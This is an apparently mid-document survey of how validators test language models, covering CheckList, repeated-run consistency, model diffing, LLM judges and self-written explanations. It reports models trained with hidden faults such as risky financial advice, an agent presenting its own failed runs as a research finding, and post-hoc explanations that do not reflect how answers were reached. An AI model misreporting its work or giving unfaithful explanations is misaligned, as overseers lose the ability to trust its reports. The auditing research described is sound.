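About half the models should be sound, and validators should not know how many. Some sound models should contain a pattern that looks odd but is harmless, because otherwise people could score well by flagging anything unusual. For some of the faulty models, the challenger should have the same fault, as often happens in practice. Validators should also have to name the fault, because someone could reject the first model just because she dislikes its use of age, without finding the problem with the code.

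Such a study would need about 90 independent judgements of faulty models in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%. If each validator judged five faulty models, the study would need at least 18 people per group, or 144 in total. In practice it would need more people, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

No study appears to have run this experiment. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues comes closest. It included models with planted faults, sound models and a group of participants who saw no explanations, but it tested each kind of explanation separately and did not let participants compare a model with a challenger model. Kaur and colleagues planted several faults in a tabular dataset but gave every participant all three kinds of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that analyses of how models reason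 are often designed for one type of failure at a time.

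## What changes when the black box is a language model?

A language model takes text, called a prompt, and writes a reply. The prompt has no columns, unlike a loan application. The reply can be any text, and it can differ between runs because the model usually chooses its words partly at random. A validator can still look at single cases, features and competing models, but she has to build much of what she would have found in a table of borrowers.

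### Prompts as test cases

The usual starting point is CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing. The tester draws a grid with one row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and one column for each of three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality** tests are simple sentences with a known right answer.
- **Invariance** tests change something that should not matter, such as the city in a complaint about an airline.
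- **Directional** tests make a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the model rate it as more positive.

The second and third types work like changing a loan applicant's reference number or adding to her debt. Templates with blanks for the verb and the noun produce hundreds of test sentences at once.

In 2019 tests, products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral failed on 100%, 90% and 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A research model with 92.7% accuracy on held-out data failed on 85% of them. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. Few studies of explanation methods have compared how many faults people find with and without the method.

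Those products returned a label or a score, which a computer can check. For free text, the tester has to write a reference answer or a list of what a good reply must contain, and somebody has to compare each reply with it.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this for 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. If a model is right in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimated chance that $k$ runs would all be right is

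$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that is right in five of six runs scores 83% on single tries, but only 5/15, or 33%, on four tries in a row. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
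| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Much of this drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model that erred at random on 1% of tries would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have scored about 70%. It did much better because it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time.

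Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Trying variants of a question helps find the consistent failures, while repeating the same prompt helps find the occasional ones. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the other three questions caused few errors. A validator who had tried only one question from that family would probably have missed the problem.

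These figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had already got wrong. The questions are also a little harder than they sound. Individual people working without tools got 90.8% of the originals right, less than the best models scored on single tries. If someone had that accuracy on every question and their errors were unrelated, they would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

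### One reply is only a sample

The most useful test for a single case is to change one feature and see whether the decision changes, but random replies weaken this test. If a deterministic loan model's decision changes when only the applicant's recorded race changes, the decision depended on race. A language model might have changed its answer even if the prompt had stayed the same, so the validator has to run both versions of the prompt many times. If the model rejects the applicant in 14 of 20 runs with one version and in 6 of 20 with the other, a difference that large would be unlikely by chance alone (p is about 0.03).

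*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing a model by the share of runs that produce each kind of answer. This works even when the validator can reach the model only through a vendor's interface. But catching rare behaviour takes many runs. If a prompt produces a dangerous reply 1% of the time, ten runs have a 90% chance of missing it.

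Sorting replies into kinds is also difficult when the replies are long. People interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had no shared way to measure how much a model's replies vary, and judged it by reading anywhere from a handful to hundreds of them. One wondered whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. That depends on how the replies will be used, so a validator needs to decide which differences matter before counting them.

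### Making columns out of text

A validator can create features by measuring or labelling each text. The simplest features are counts. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares models by the length of their answers, the range of their vocabulary and how often they include disclaimers. Anyone can repeat such counts and get the same result, but they are weak evidence of whether an answer is good.

Assigning topics requires judgement, and researchers often leave this to another language model. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) used a model to sort requests for advice into seven topics, and two people labelled some of the same requests. One labeller agreed with the model on 89% of the requests that labeller found unambiguous, and most of the disagreements involved requests the labeller was unsure about. The paper then used the topics to check another finding. One way of phrasing requests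 seemed to get fewer direct answers, but this could have been because people used that phrasing on topics the models had less information about. The gap appeared within all seven topics, ranging from 19 to 54 percentage points, so topic alone could not explain it.

A more ambitious approach, from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), turns the skills that a question requires into features. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains how it works:

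1. Researchers write a scoring guide for each kind of reasoning or knowledge that a question might demand.
2. A language model applies every guide to every question and gives one number each time. This produces a table with a row for each question and a column for each demand.
3. The model under test answers the questions, and the researchers record which answers are right.
4. They relate success and failure to the demands. A separate predictor, called an assessor, learns to estimate from a new question's demands whether the model will get it right.

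The method produced 16,108 scores for each demand. To validate them, people compared different raters' scores and used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds. This supports the claim that the scores measure the demands they are named after. It doesn't show that a high demand for logical reasoning, for example, makes the model fail, because questions that need more logic may also be longer or use rarer words.

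A language model can also suggest the features. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) prompts one to name specific features of the text that distinguish questions an AI got wrong from those it got right, and to avoid vague words such as "complex". The suggestions remain unconfirmed until someone tests them on new questions.

Once the table exists, a validator can run a slice search on it, as she would for loans. But she can't test the language model itself by shuffling a column or drawing a profile. Changing "logical reasoning" from 2 to 4 in the table doesn't change the question, so the result would describe the assessor. She has to rewrite the prompt instead, which may change several things at once.

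A cleaner test is to add one clause to a scenario and compare the replies. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes an experiment with three versions of a small language model and 93 scenarios that called for urgent care. The researchers wrote each scenario with and without a clause that made it sound more serious, then used McNemar's test on the pairs to compare how often the replies recommended urgent care. They set the models to always output the most probable next word, which makes the results repeatable, but people who use a model with its normal settings may see different behaviour. They detected urgent advice by searching for fixed phrases, which could miss the same advice in other words.

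### Comparing language models

Some tools help people read two models' replies side by side. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) describes one, LLM Comparator, which shows paired replies next to overall results from an automatic judge and lets users break the results down by groups of prompts. This helps users work out why one model won, but they still have to read the replies and notice the pattern themselves.

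Other methods describe the pattern in words. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. Their program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group in one sentence, such as "Model A uses more tables". "Model A" was the model that showed the pattern in most of the group's differences.

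A judge then checked each sentence $h$ on 500 new prompts. Its verdict $J$ was 1 if the described behaviour appeared more strongly in the expected model, −1 if it appeared more strongly in the other, and 0 if it was absent from both replies. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{J \ne 0\}}{500} \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \ne 0\}}$$

A validator needs both the accuracy and the frequency of each reported difference. The researchers had trained one model to give risky financial advice, and the method correctly reported that it gave harmful advice. That report had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Ranking differences by frequency alone could have put the most important one far down the list.

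Another model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman. The method missed this, as did a second method that compared the replies using the internal features of another language model. The model never stated the assumption in its replies to these prompts, few of which gave it a reason to. Prompts that touch on the fault would help, but the validator would have to suspect the fault already to choose them.

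The method worked better on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where it found undocumented changes. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of replies, compared with 0.7% for the older one, and the researchers confirmed the increase with a simple text search. Like a decision tree trained on disagreements between loan models, the method's descriptions show where two models differ but not which one is better.

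### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Overall scores can hide such differences, as they did for loan models A and B. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

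The score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfies. Epoch had tested earlier models the same way in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of the kind of error that can lose points. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on reply length, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A person would have to catch this mistake before anyone could use the work.

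Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the later round was similar in size, the 17-point gap could depend a lot on which tasks Epoch chose. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 19 points more consistent than the other model on the easy questions from Kelly and colleagues. The tie on the index is therefore little help in choosing between the two models, and a validator would do better to test both on the work she wants done.

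Breaking an index down by subject can also help. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of replies takes too long, so most of these studies used a language model to grade or label at least some of the text. The model's mistakes then become part of the results. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the easy questions and had a model from another company review the answers marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3% of them as possibly acceptable. It did not review the answers marked right, so nobody knows how many of those were wrong. Such missed errors matter more in validation than acceptable answers marked wrong, because the aim is to find faults.

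Two judges can also agree on some questions and differ on others. When Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each labelled the failures, they gave the same main cause for 84% of them, but Fable found hedging in 19% of the failures and Gemini in 13%. Both judges were also among the models being tested. A validator who relies on a judge should grade a random sample of replies herself, including ones that passed, and measure how often the judge passes bad replies and how often it fails good ones.

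### Models that change after testing

The company that hosts a language model can replace it at any time, whereas a bank that keeps a loan model on its own computers can rerun it years later. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers knew about the switch and left out the older model, but a customer who did not know would have kept relying on test results for the withdrawn model. This pace of change helps explain why the US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI.

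A sensible precaution is to store a fixed set of prompts with many replies to each, then rerun the set regularly and whenever the vendor announces a new version. When replies are random, a single changed reply does not prove that the model has changed, so the validator should compare how often each kind of reply occurs. The validator could then use the method of Kempf and colleagues to look for changes that the stored tests were not designed to catch.

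### Explanations that the model writes itself

A validator can also ask a language model to explain its answer in words, which needs no extra software and gives a result that is easy to read. But Hossain and colleagues point out that an explanation can agree with a model's answer without reflecting how the model reached it. In their own study of a model that answers questions about images, the model gave its answer first and then wrote an explanation to fit it.

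In interviews about how people check such explanations, nine researchers and practitioners all said that automated judges and scores were becoming a popular choice. Five of them were research scientists at large technology companies, and these five almost always used automated methods for open-ended text because human grading takes too long. One professor's team had people grade a small part of the data and compared their grades with the automatic ones. Several interviewees found the scores hard to interpret or verify. One said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". Trusting a score for that reason carries the same risk as accepting an explanation because it fits expectations.

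The researchers then built ExCritique, a program that displays three scores for each explanation and the evidence behind them. The first is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms. The second is the share of relevant objects and ideas that the explanation mentions. The third measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives.

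In one example, a model called the relationship between a cow and a sheep symbiotic, when the right answer was competitive. Its explanation scored 1.0 for mentioning relevant things because it named both animals. For the third score, a separate program rated how well the explanation supported each answer, giving 0.915 to "symbiotic" and 0.995 to "competitive". The score was 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995), or 0.48, so the explanation supported the right answer slightly better than the model's answer.

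Sixteen people, 12 of them PhD students, spent ten minutes looking for problems using ExCritique and ten using a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. They flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). Nobody checked whether the flagged examples were real errors, so some of the extra ones may have been false alarms.

None of the three scores measures faithfulness, because an explanation could describe the image perfectly and support the right answer even if the model had guessed from the wording of the question. A validator can test the explanation as a claim. For example, if a model writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, the validator can lower the debts in the prompt, run it many times and see whether refusals become less frequent. If they don't, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. If they do,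 debt matters, but something the explanation left out might matter too.
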